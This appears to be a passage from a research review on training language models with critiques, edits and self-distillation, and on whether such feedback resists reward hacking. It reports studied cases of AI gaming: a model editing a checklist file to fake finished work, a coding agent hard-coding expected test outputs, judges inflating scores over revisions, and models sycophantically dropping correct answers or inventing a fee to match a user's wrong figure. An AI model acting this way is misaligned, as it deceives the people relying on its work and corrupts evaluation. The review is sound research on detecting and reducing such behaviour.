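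However, the revisions changed much of the wording. On average, an original and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate answers by Llama. In one example, Llama said that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, when the correct number was three. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and lengthened the conclusion. A policy trained on this pair learns to prefer the embellishment as well as the correction.

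The experiment applied very little optimization pressure to the judge. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used, picking the better of two answers moves the output distribution by only $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$ nats. Preference training can move the policy further than that, but the judge never rated new answers from a policy that was being trained to raise its ratings. The comparison therefore supports revisions as efficient training data, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would resist gaming better than a score over a long run of reinforcement learning.

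The researchers also changed the training objective. Direct preference optimization only requires the winner's probability to rise relative to the loser's, so both can fall. It can also raise a winner that is worse than what the policy normally writes. With $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, one of their alternatives is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y')\big) + \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)\big),$$

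which always pushes the revision $y'$ up and the original $y$ down. Each push weakens as that answer's probability moves away from its starting value. At $r_\theta = 4$, it is about 7% as strong as at the start. This limits how much training can gain from any one pair, though the researchers proposed it for control and stability, not to prevent gaming. Another version lowers the probability of both answers, for policies that are already better than the winners in the data.

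### Separate models for feedback and editing

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained one model to write feedback on answers and another to edit the answers in response. They recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries to write feedback on answers to general, technical, coding and multilingual requests. Separate groups then edited the answers to follow that feedback.

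An editor trained only to imitate these edits returned the answer unchanged in about 30% of cases, even when the feedback named clear problems. Human editors leave most of an answer alone, so a model that copies the original already predicts most of the tokens correctly. Smaller edits make this problem worse because copying then gives a lower imitation loss.

The researchers trained a reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged answers and to edits that ignored the feedback, then used it to train the editor in a short stage of reinforcement learning. The copying stopped, and the edited answers became about 14% longer on the MT Bench benchmark. The editor had therefore learned from a reward model's scores before any policy learned from its edits.

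To build training data for other models, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B write several drafts for each prompt. Their two models produced feedback and edits for each draft, and a reward model picked one edited answer. Three models then learned to imitate the chosen answers. Arena Hard, the benchmark in the table, is an earlier version of the benchmark on which a policy scored well by inventing usage rules.

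| Model trained | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after | Characters per answer before | Characters per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 | 1,320 | 3,380 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 | 1,828 | 2,838 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 | 2,200 | 2,508 |

The other two models' large gains may come mostly from imitating Nemotron, which wrote the drafts and already scored 85.0, rather than from editing. Nemotron's own gain of 3.4 points better indicates how much editing and selection added. Selection may account for more of that gain than editing, because using a reward model to pick the best of 16 unedited Nemotron answers gave a score of 88.5. A run trained on selected but unedited answers would have separated the two effects.

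People also compared the full editing system's answers with Nemotron's ordinary answers. They did not rate answers from the models trained to imitate the system. Of 44 usable prompts, they judged the edited answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If there were no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

### Learning from a second attempt

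Song and colleagues use a critique to produce a better second attempt, then train the policy to write something like it on the first try. Their loss shows what the critique contributes. Let $z$ be a prompt containing the question $x$, the first attempt and the critique. The policy writes its revision $y'$ after reading $z$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid z)}\,A(x,y')\right],$$

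where $A$ is an estimate of the revision's reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference distribution, held fixed during the update. If the reference is the policy that wrote the revision and $A$ is the reward $R$ itself, the ratio exactly cancels the effect of having read the critique:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid z)}\,R(x,y')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

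The right-hand side is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning. In this version, the critique helps the policy find good answers sooner, but the policy still maximises the same score, and an exploit earns as high a score as before.

In practice, the researchers drop the ratio. It is a product over tokens, so if each token of a 500-token revision is 2% less likely without the critique, the whole revision gets a weight of $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004. A few revisions with large weights would dominate the updates. Without the ratio, training stays closer to imitation, but it still weights each revision by its reward relative to the policy's first attempts. In experiments, using the first attempts as the baseline beat both the usual GRPO baseline and imitation of successful revisions alone.

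The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques from a much larger Qwen3 model. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where a program checks the answer, first-attempt accuracy reached 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO on rewards alone. The method did worse when they replaced each critique with a statement of whether the previous answer was correct, so the critiques provided useful information beyond correctness.

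For creative writing, language model judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the policies on LitBench, a set of story-writing prompts, and also tested them on WritingBench, which covers other kinds of writing.

| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO on first attempts | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO on both attempts | 6.41 | 6.29 |
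| Learning from the second attempt | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Predicting the critique | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Learning from the second attempt gave the highest score on both benchmarks, but the gain was 4.6 points on LitBench and only 1.0 on WritingBench. The difference could mean the policy learned what earns high scores from the LitBench judge. It could equally mean that practice at stories helps less with other writing, or that the WritingBench judge spreads its scores less widely. Tracking a gold evaluator's scores on the same stories throughout training would help distinguish these explanations.

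The last row comes from another of their methods, in which the policy also learns to predict the critique of its answer. This did even better on the logic puzzles, at 88.0%. But the policy still trains on the reward, so a score determines which answers become more likely.

### Rereading an answer with feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which trains a model using feedback without asking it for a revised answer. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message from running its code. The same model then rereads the answer with the feedback in its prompt, and training uses the self-distillation loss already described, with the feedback in place of the critique. In effect, SDPO is GRPO with a separate advantage for each token instead of one for the whole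 answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that it should leave out $n$. With that feedback in the prompt, the model's token probabilities changed mainly around the mistake.

SDPO's advantage contains no reward, but a score can still influence the policy through the prompt. If another attempt at the same question passed the verifier, the prompt presents it as the correct solution. If SDPO had been used in Moya and colleagues' experiment with the faulty verifier, an attempt that copied the hint would have passed and been shown as the correct solution for the other attempts, which would have spread the exploit.

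Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on tasks with checkable answers, where persuasive writing doesn't help. On programming problems with error messages as feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. On science questions and tool use without such feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on biology. The science and tool-use results are the highest accuracy reached within a fixed training time, so they would not show any later decline.

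This kind of feedback may also become less useful as training continues. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues argue in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) that SDPO stalls because nothing trains the model to interpret feedback better as the policy improves. They added a step that trains this ability, using the verifier's results to teach the model which attempts succeeded. Their method beat SDPO on science and code, but it made training depend on a score again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward still worked best for difficult mathematics and for models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Self-distillation tended to collapse in those settings, and the extra step only delayed the collapse.

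### The same rubric as text and as a score

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about gaming. A rubric is a list of weighted requirements for answering a particular question. For a question about the disease caused by long-term vitamin B1 deficiency, one requirement is that the answer names beriberi. Usually, a judge marks each requirement as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of requirements met.

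Rezaei and colleagues instead give the rubric to a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy answers without the rubric, and self-distillation moves its probabilities towards the frozen copy's, using a capped measure of the difference between them. This training uses no judge. The researchers compared the method with GRPO, using the same rubrics, questions, starting models and number of training steps. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for GRPO, and the more capable GPT-5.4 evaluated both methods.

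Rubric distillation and GRPO raised average scores by almost the same amount. The gains were 6.1 and 5.9 percentage points on medical questions, and 4.9 and 4.5 points on science questions. But with the two older Qwen-2.5 models, GRPO's answers were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as those from rubric distillation by the end of training. With the 7-billion-parameter version, GRPO's score also fell from its peak, by 1.3 points on medicine and 2.7 on science. The newer Qwen3 models didn't show the same pattern, and their GRPO answers to science questions became shorter.

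The researchers then checked medical answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model for false claims. GPT-5.4 listed every factual claim in the answers to 300 questions and marked each as correct, incorrect or invented. The table gives averages per answer, with incorrect and invented claims both counted as false.

| | Claims | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.84 | 11.01 | 4.83 | 30.5% |
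| After GRPO | 38.40 | 21.07 | 17.33 | 45.1% |
| After rubric distillation | 25.80 | 16.75 | 9.05 | 35.1% |

GRPO added about 23 claims per answer, and 55% of them were false. Rubric distillation added about 10, of which 42% were false. GRPO's answers also contained more correct claims. The judge could mark a requirement as met even when the claim behind it was wrong, and it deducted nothing for errors in the extra claims, so the policy could raise its reward by making more claims.

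Rubric distillation has no such incentive because its target is fixed, which fits the argument that imitation doesn't search. But it still made answers less accurate, and its target limits how much the policy can improve. The starting model improved when it could read the rubric, and distillation achieved only about a fifth of that improvement on the medical test set and about a ninth on science questions.

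This evidence has important limits. The audit covered one model on one subject, and GPT-5.4 checked the claims without searching the web. GPT-4o-mini was also a fairly weak judge. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge instead, GRPO matched rubric distillation on medicine and beat it on science, by 39.2% to 35.9%. GRPO's answers were still longer, but the audit didn't cover these runs, so a better judge might have reduced the difference in false claims.

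A rubric also differs from an edit because it states what any good answer should contain, whereas a critic responds to a particular answer. The researchers tried something closer to a revision by showing the frozen model a finished answer written with the rubric in view. The results were 2 to 3 points worse than when they showed it the rubric itself. A single answer may omit requirements or have quirks of style, and the policy learns those too.

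Text shown only during training can also affect what a policy learns to write. The frozen Qwen3 models reason before they answer, and they referred to the rubric in over 70% of their reasoning on medical questions, although they were told not to mention it in the answer. A policy that imitated this reasoning would learn to cite criteria it had never seen. The researchers therefore trained only on the final answer, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

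### Training only on the criticized passage

Self-distillation assumes that extra information changes a model's probabilities in the right places. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* by marking the sentences in which models made mistakes on logic and mathematics problems. When a model reread its wrong answer alongside a correct solution, its probabilities changed barely more at the mistakes than elsewhere. When it reread the answer with a critique by GPT-5.2, which had seen the same solution, its probabilities changed much more at the mistakes, usually making what the model had written less likely.

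Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason it was wrong. The quotation mainly affected where the model changed its probabilities, and the reason affected how it changed them. The effect was weaker when models critiqued their own answers. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, quoted something near a real mistake in only about 20% of its wrong answers, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.2.

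For training, the researchers applied the critique only to the quoted sentence and the next 50 tokens, and used only the part of the signal that makes the policy's own words less likely. A mistaken critique can therefore discourage a correct step, but it can't directly insert false text the way a bad revision can. This is a tighter limit than asking an editor to change as little as possible.

Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was trained on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps and tested on larger puzzles. GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy, and adding the critique raised this by 5.5 points. Adding the critique to a stronger method, which combined GRPO with self-distillation from correct solutions, raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.6%. When the policy wrote its own critiques, it reached 59.3%.

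All of these runs kept the verifier's reward and used the verifier to select which answers received a critique. The critic always had a correct solution. Under these conditions, the critique helped the policy identify which part of an answer to change. The puzzles have known answers, so the policy had little opportunity for the kind of gaming that happens with a learned judge.

A smaller test used the critique to train on puzzles that a related model had never solved in 64 attempts. Every answer in a group usually failed on these puzzles, so the reward gave GRPO nothing to learn from. Training with the critique solved two of the three puzzles that GRPO alone never solved, though this was a single run on four puzzles.

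### The missing comparison

None of these researchers trained matched policies on edits and on scores from the same evaluator while tracking a gold evaluator's scores throughout. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had the same model edit and judge, but they never tested the judge against a policy adapting to it. Rezaei and colleagues tracked quality during training and used the same rubrics for both methods. However, GPT-4o-mini applied the rubrics for GRPO, while the starting model received them for distillation, so part of the difference could come from the choice of model rather than the form of the feedback.

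| Study | Who writes the edit | Does a score still select? | Main comparison | Evidence about gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI*, first stage | The helpful starting model | No | Models trained on human preferences | Indirect: human ratings |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* | The model, following feedback | Yes, among revisions | Training on human summaries | Indirect: summary quality |
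| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | No, the revision always wins | GPT-4-turbo as judge | Indirect: benchmark scores |
| Wang and colleagues (*HelpSteer3*) | A trained editor | Yes, in training the editor and choosing answers | The same models before training | Indirect: benchmark scores and answer length |
| Song and colleagues | The policy, after a critique | Yes, it weights each revision | GRPO | Indirect: verified answers and judges' scores |
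| Hübotter and colleagues | Nobody; the policy rereads its answer | Yes, in choosing example solutions | GRPO | Indirect: verified answers |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Nobody; a frozen model reads a rubric | Not in training | GRPO with the same rubrics | Direct: audit of false claims |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Nobody; a critic quotes and explains errors | Yes, the verifier's reward remains | GRPO with and without critiques | Indirect: verified answers |

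## Does repeated revision drift towards pleasing the critic?

A policy can revise the same answer many times while its weights stay fixed, because each new critique is added to its input. Gaming can arise in this loop before any training. If developers later train on the final revision, the policy also learns whatever habits the loop produced.

### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran the founding experiment on 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. One model played both judge and author. As judge, it scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and wrote comments and suggestions. As author, it then rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds,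 which made four versions of the loop and, across the 23 essays, 92 sequences per model.

The researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same criteria. Three annotators rated each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores began close to the annotators', then climbed and stayed high. The annotators' scores stalled and fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising.

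The gap appeared when the author and judge roles both saw one earlier round, and it grew when both saw three. It was not statistically significant when one role saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

Another of their results suggests that the inflated scores came more from the judge's memory of the conversation than from the essays. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the annotators'. The essays therefore contained nothing that fooled the model on a first reading, unlike the invented usage policy that fooled GPT-4.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps the judge gave an essay a higher score when the conversation included advice that the essay had followed. If so, scoring in a new conversation would remove most of the inflation, but not the drop in quality.

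GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the gap was smaller and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to show that more capable ones drift less.

No program selected among the essays, because each revision replaced the last. But the author read the judge's scores along with its suggestions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of proposed edits. Repeating the experiment with the scores hidden would isolate it.

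### Self-assessment rises faster than quality

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far six models overrated their own work during ten rounds of revision. With $\hat{s}_i$ for a model's score of its own output $i$ and $s_i$ for the true score, the bias over $n$ outputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{s}_i - s_i).$$

Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, to a minimum of −25. Most tests estimated the true score by automatically comparing translations with reference translations. As a check, a graduate student scored a sample of Yoruba-to-English translations and found no measurable improvement after ten rounds. Over the same rounds, the bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

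In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. In GPT-4's first translation, healthy rats developed the disease. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then to "elaborated". The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

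This loop did select revisions by score, because the model kept a revision only if it rated it higher than the previous version. Random errors in those ratings would be enough to produce some inflation. The revisions did become more fluent by a separate automatic measure, so the models were polishing sentences without correcting their meaning.

Repeated revision worked when the critique carried information that the translating model lacked. The researchers replaced the self-critique with feedback from a model that could see the reference translation. This model reported each error's location, type and severity, but gave no correction. GPT-4 then fixed the sentence about the mice within two revisions, bringing its human score to −1, and translations by all three models tested improved steadily.

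### Discovering exploits through feedback

During revision, a model can also find an exploit that it would almost never try at first. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a research checklist that they could not honestly complete. The only way to earn a high reward was to edit the checklist file so that the work looked finished. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward and wrote a reflection on how to do better. GPT-4o mini never edited the file in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sequences of attempts with reflection. Among the more capable models, the rate reached 97%.

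Here, more capable models gamed the score more often, whereas GPT-4 did so less than GPT-3.5 in essay editing. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A model can improve an essay honestly, but the checklist rewarded only deception, so models that were better at using feedback found the deception sooner. The feedback was a number, and the only critique was the model's own reflection on it, so the result is evidence about revising for a score with the help of written reflection.

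An edit to a model's standing instructions can carry an exploit into every later answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote the prompt of a system for identifying defects. The judge favoured certain keywords in the system's explanations, so the optimizer made every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defect reports stayed the same. A person reading the new prompt could have spotted the boilerplate, but no one reads the prompt in a loop that accepts edits on the judge's score alone.

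### Does the drift persist in newer models?

Recent results are more favourable to feedback. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in every pairing of writer and grader. The writer obtained data, analysed it and wrote a short paper. The grader scored the project on 26 criteria and commented on each, and the writer then revised the project twice. Average scores rose from 59% to 76%, although about a third of the increase came from fewer projects receiving zero.

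Models still scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than other graders did. But those other graders also gave higher scores to projects revised with feedback, averaging 78%, compared with 74% for projects whose writers had the same time to revise but no feedback. The improvement was therefore not limited to scores from the grader that gave the feedback.

Drift had less opportunity to develop in this loop than in the essay experiment. There were only two revisions, and the writer began each one in a new session with its files, a report on whether the code ran, and the latest grades and comments. No people graded the projects, so an error that all seven models overlooked would not lower the scores. Some obvious errors survived revision. In 44% of the final projects, the writer misidentified itself as a model from a different developer.

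Quality can also fall during revision without any drift towards the critic. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into HTML, list the errors in its own output and revise it seven times. A program scored every version from 0 to 1 against the correct table. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 42% of tables getting worse and 24% improving. On 272 tables from other documents, the average score hardly changed.

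Kim then removed the list of errors and left only a general instruction to improve the table. On the 99 tables that went through both versions of the loop, the decline was the same size. The damage came from regenerating the whole table, which gave the model a chance to break correct parts. An instruction to preserve the structure made severe losses rarer but did not raise average accuracy. This is another reason to prefer small edits to full rewrites, since a program that changes one cell leaves the others alone.

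### Self-critique in coding agents

Coding agents revise their work for much longer. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of each feature, and withheld tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. The gap between pass rates on the visible and withheld tests was much larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

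An agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the version with the higher visible score. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features that worked alone failed when combined, which may be ordinary incompetence, so the gap between visible and hidden scores overstates how much gaming took place.

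In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe earlier experiments that tested whether self-critique helps. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps speeding up code for graphics processors or improving algorithms for problems such as scheduling. The researchers counted a run as gaming if it improved the public score but not a more realistic private one. In some runs, the agent occasionally reviewed its past changes and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and any warning went into its later prompts.

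| When the agent reviewed its work | Gaming, graphics code | Gaming, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a rise in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after 15% of steps reduced gaming on graphics code, but reviewing slightly more or less often did not. This has no obvious explanation and may be chance. Reviewing after a rise in the score gave the best result on graphics code and the worst on algorithms, which had only ten problems. In every version, the search still chose among candidates by their public scores, so selection favoured the exploit even after an accurate warning.

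Selection by a score doesn't always make gaming worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed agents that rewrote the software around their own models, where a numeric grade determined which versions were kept. Later versions gamed less often on 38 held-out tests with graphics code, even though the grade had never measured gaming. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

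### Accepting a wrong criticism

A policy that follows every critique will also follow the mistaken ones. Suppose a share $a$ of its first answers are correct. If criticism makes it abandon a correct answer with probability $h$ and fix a wrong one with probability $f$, its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)f.$$

Criticism helps only if $(1-a)f > ah$, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ is the rate at which revision fixes wrong answers, and $h$ is the rate at which it spoils correct ones. At 50% accuracy, $f$ only has to exceed $h$, but at 90% it has to be more than nine times $h$. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does more harm as the policy improves.

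Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, measured these changes in older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor that didn't know the right answer checked whether each model's reasoning supported its conclusion, and the model then answered again. On questions about cause and effect, five models abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers under the strictest version of the audit. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy still rose by 9.7 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 2.2 points, a drop small enough to be chance. Models failed to correct about half of the errors the auditor detected. Harmful changes were more than ten times as common on the cause-and-effect questions as on school mathematics.

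The effect of the auditor's tone depended on the task. An authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers to causal questions 14.8 points more often, without fixing more wrong ones. In mathematics, where a user had supplied a wrong hint, Claude's accuracy rose from 95.4% to 98.0% after a firm audit and fell to 94.4% after a polite one. In one case, Claude had correctly calculated an overspend of $9,500. The polite auditor mentioned the user's figure of $11,403 and asked whether a setup fee was missing. Claude used this suggestion to justify the wrong answer, inventing a fee to reach the user's figure.

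The measurements depend on the judge. According to GPT-4o, Claude fixed 30 more causal answers than it spoiled. According to GPT-5.2, which judged the same answers, Claude spoiled 11 more than it fixed.

In programming, the false criticism can be a faulty test. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests and showed models a failing test after each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up correct programs to satisfy the false tests. Most models rarely hard-coded the false output. More often, they reinterpreted the problem and solved a different one, which makes the damage harder to notice.

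Reinforcement learning on code made this worse, raising the number of such changes from 229 to 855 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Adding false tests to the training data cut the number to 85, but the model trained this way did slightly worse on a separate set of programming problems, apparently because it had also become more reluctant to follow correct feedback.

### Rewarding the right response to criticism

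*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to distinguish helpful from harmful changes to their answers. The model answers a science question, receives a comment and answers again. The reward depends on both answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correction | 1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | Robustness | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
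| Correct | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

The researchers randomly assigned comments that challenged the answer, supported it or neutrally asked for a check. A comment's tone therefore gave no clue about whether the answer was right, so the model had to recheck its own reasoning.

An ordinary reward for the final answer penalizes spoiling a correct answer and failing to fix a wrong one equally. Under ReCrit, spoiling a correct answer lowers the reward by 1.6 compared with keeping it, and failing to fix a wrong one lowers it by 1.1 compared with fixing it. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, one of which is right, and the model assigns probability $q$ to its first choice being correct. Switching gives a higher expected reward only if $1.1(1-q) > 1.6q$, or $q$ is below about 41%, compared with 50% under the ordinary reward.

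The table also assigns a higher reward for correcting a mistake than for being right both times. Using it to train the first answer would therefore encourage mistakes that are easy to fix, as would rewarding the improvement from revision. The researchers mainly trained the second answer, which reduces that incentive, and first-answer accuracy changed little.

Across three science benchmarks, average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one.

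| Training of the 9B model | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| ReCrit, without the final module | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| ReCrit, complete | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Rewarding only the final answer increased both corrections and spoiled correct answers, and the two nearly cancelled out. ReCrit's reward and weighting increased corrections and reduced spoiled answers. The final module is a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. It added many corrections, but it also left more correct answers spoiled than before any training. Some of its gain may come from solving the question again, which has little to do with handling criticism.

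ReCrit requires labels showing which answers are correct, so it suits closed questions better than essays. If a learned judge supplied those labels, a policy could earn the reward for correction with a second answer that only looked better than the first.

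## How can a critic corrupt the revisions it proposes?

Critics usually need training before their critiques are useful, and training them to imitate good critiques doesn't help much. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model. Its accuracy at judging whether solutions to hard competition problems were correct rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its solutions using these critiques, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using its own untrained critiques. The trained critic often located an error without explaining how to fix it.

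Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for the critic. As with the HelpSteer3 editor, that reward then shapes the edits even if the policy only imitates them. If the critic learns a habit because it raises the reward, the policy can pick up the same habit from the revisions.

### Rewarding a correct revision

If the answers are checkable, the obvious test of a critique is whether the revision comes out right. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $y'$ be the revision. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, kept the policy fixed and trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics with three such rewards:

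$$r_{\text{refine}} = R(x,y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = R(x,y') - R(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a wrong answer becomes correct} \\ 0.2 & \text{if a correct answer stays correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the revision is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_{\Delta}$, the critic became conservative. It encouraged the policy to keep its answers, so revision spoiled fewer correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. With $r_{\text{correction}}$, the critic became aggressive, and revision fixed more wrong answers but still spoiled correct ones. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers but worse at judging the other kind.

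The formulas explain much of this. The original answer is already right or wrong before the critic writes anything, so $r_{\Delta}$ ranks critiques of that answer exactly as $r_{\text{refine}}$ does. Now suppose the critic believes an answer is correct with probability $p$, and the policy leaves approved answers alone. With $f$ and $h$ again for the rates at which revision fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones, a request for changes pays under $r_{\text{refine}}$ only if

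$$p < \frac{f}{f+h}.$$

Under $r_{\text{correction}}$, the condition is $p < f/(f+0.2h)$, because spoiling a correct answer costs only 0.2. If $f$ and $h$ are equal, the thresholds are 50% and 83%. A critic trained on $r_{\text{correction}}$ therefore does best by demanding changes to answers that it is 80% sure are right. (ReCrit's reward for the model being revised has the opposite emphasis, since spoiling a correct answer is its costliest outcome.)

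Xi and colleagues fixed the problem by training the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on the original answer and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward is $r_{\text{refine}}$ plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on a harder mathematics benchmark, with the policy and critic built from the same base model.

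| Critic | 3B: accuracy after revision | 3B: correct verdicts | 7B: accuracy after revision | 7B: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded only through the revision | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The critic's verdicts improved far more than the revisions did, so recognizing that an answer is wrong isn't enough to correct it. Both rewards also matter in the second stage. Without the verdict reward and the KL penalty, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy fell to 77.7%, and accuracy after revision fell to 47.3%. On a set of multiple-choice problems, the critic trained by imitation lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%.

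Tang and colleagues also reward correct verdicts, but they restrict the reward for revision to cases where the original solution is wrong and the critic recognises this. With $m$ sampled revisions $y'_i$, the reward in those cases is

$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x,y'_i).$$

In all other cases the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. It can't earn the revision reward for a solution that was already right, and it gains nothing by calling a correct solution wrong. Rewarding verdicts alone raised the policy's accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and adding the revision reward raised it to 21.2%. For a policy that already reasoned at length, adding the revision reward raised accuracy only from 55.1% to 56.3% on the same competition and lowered it from 73.5% to 72.8% on the previous year's.

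### Handing over the answer

A critic that can solve the problem can take a shortcut by stating the answer. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that gave away the solution from their imitation data. But the reward they used later depends only on whether the revisions are correct, so a critique that consisted of the answer would still earn full reward.

A project on rewriting questions ran into the same problem. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a model to rephrase a question $x$ as a clearer question $x'$ for other models to solve. The refiner earned a reward when the solver got the right answer $y^*$, which it could bring about by slipping the answer into the question. They therefore subtract a penalty:

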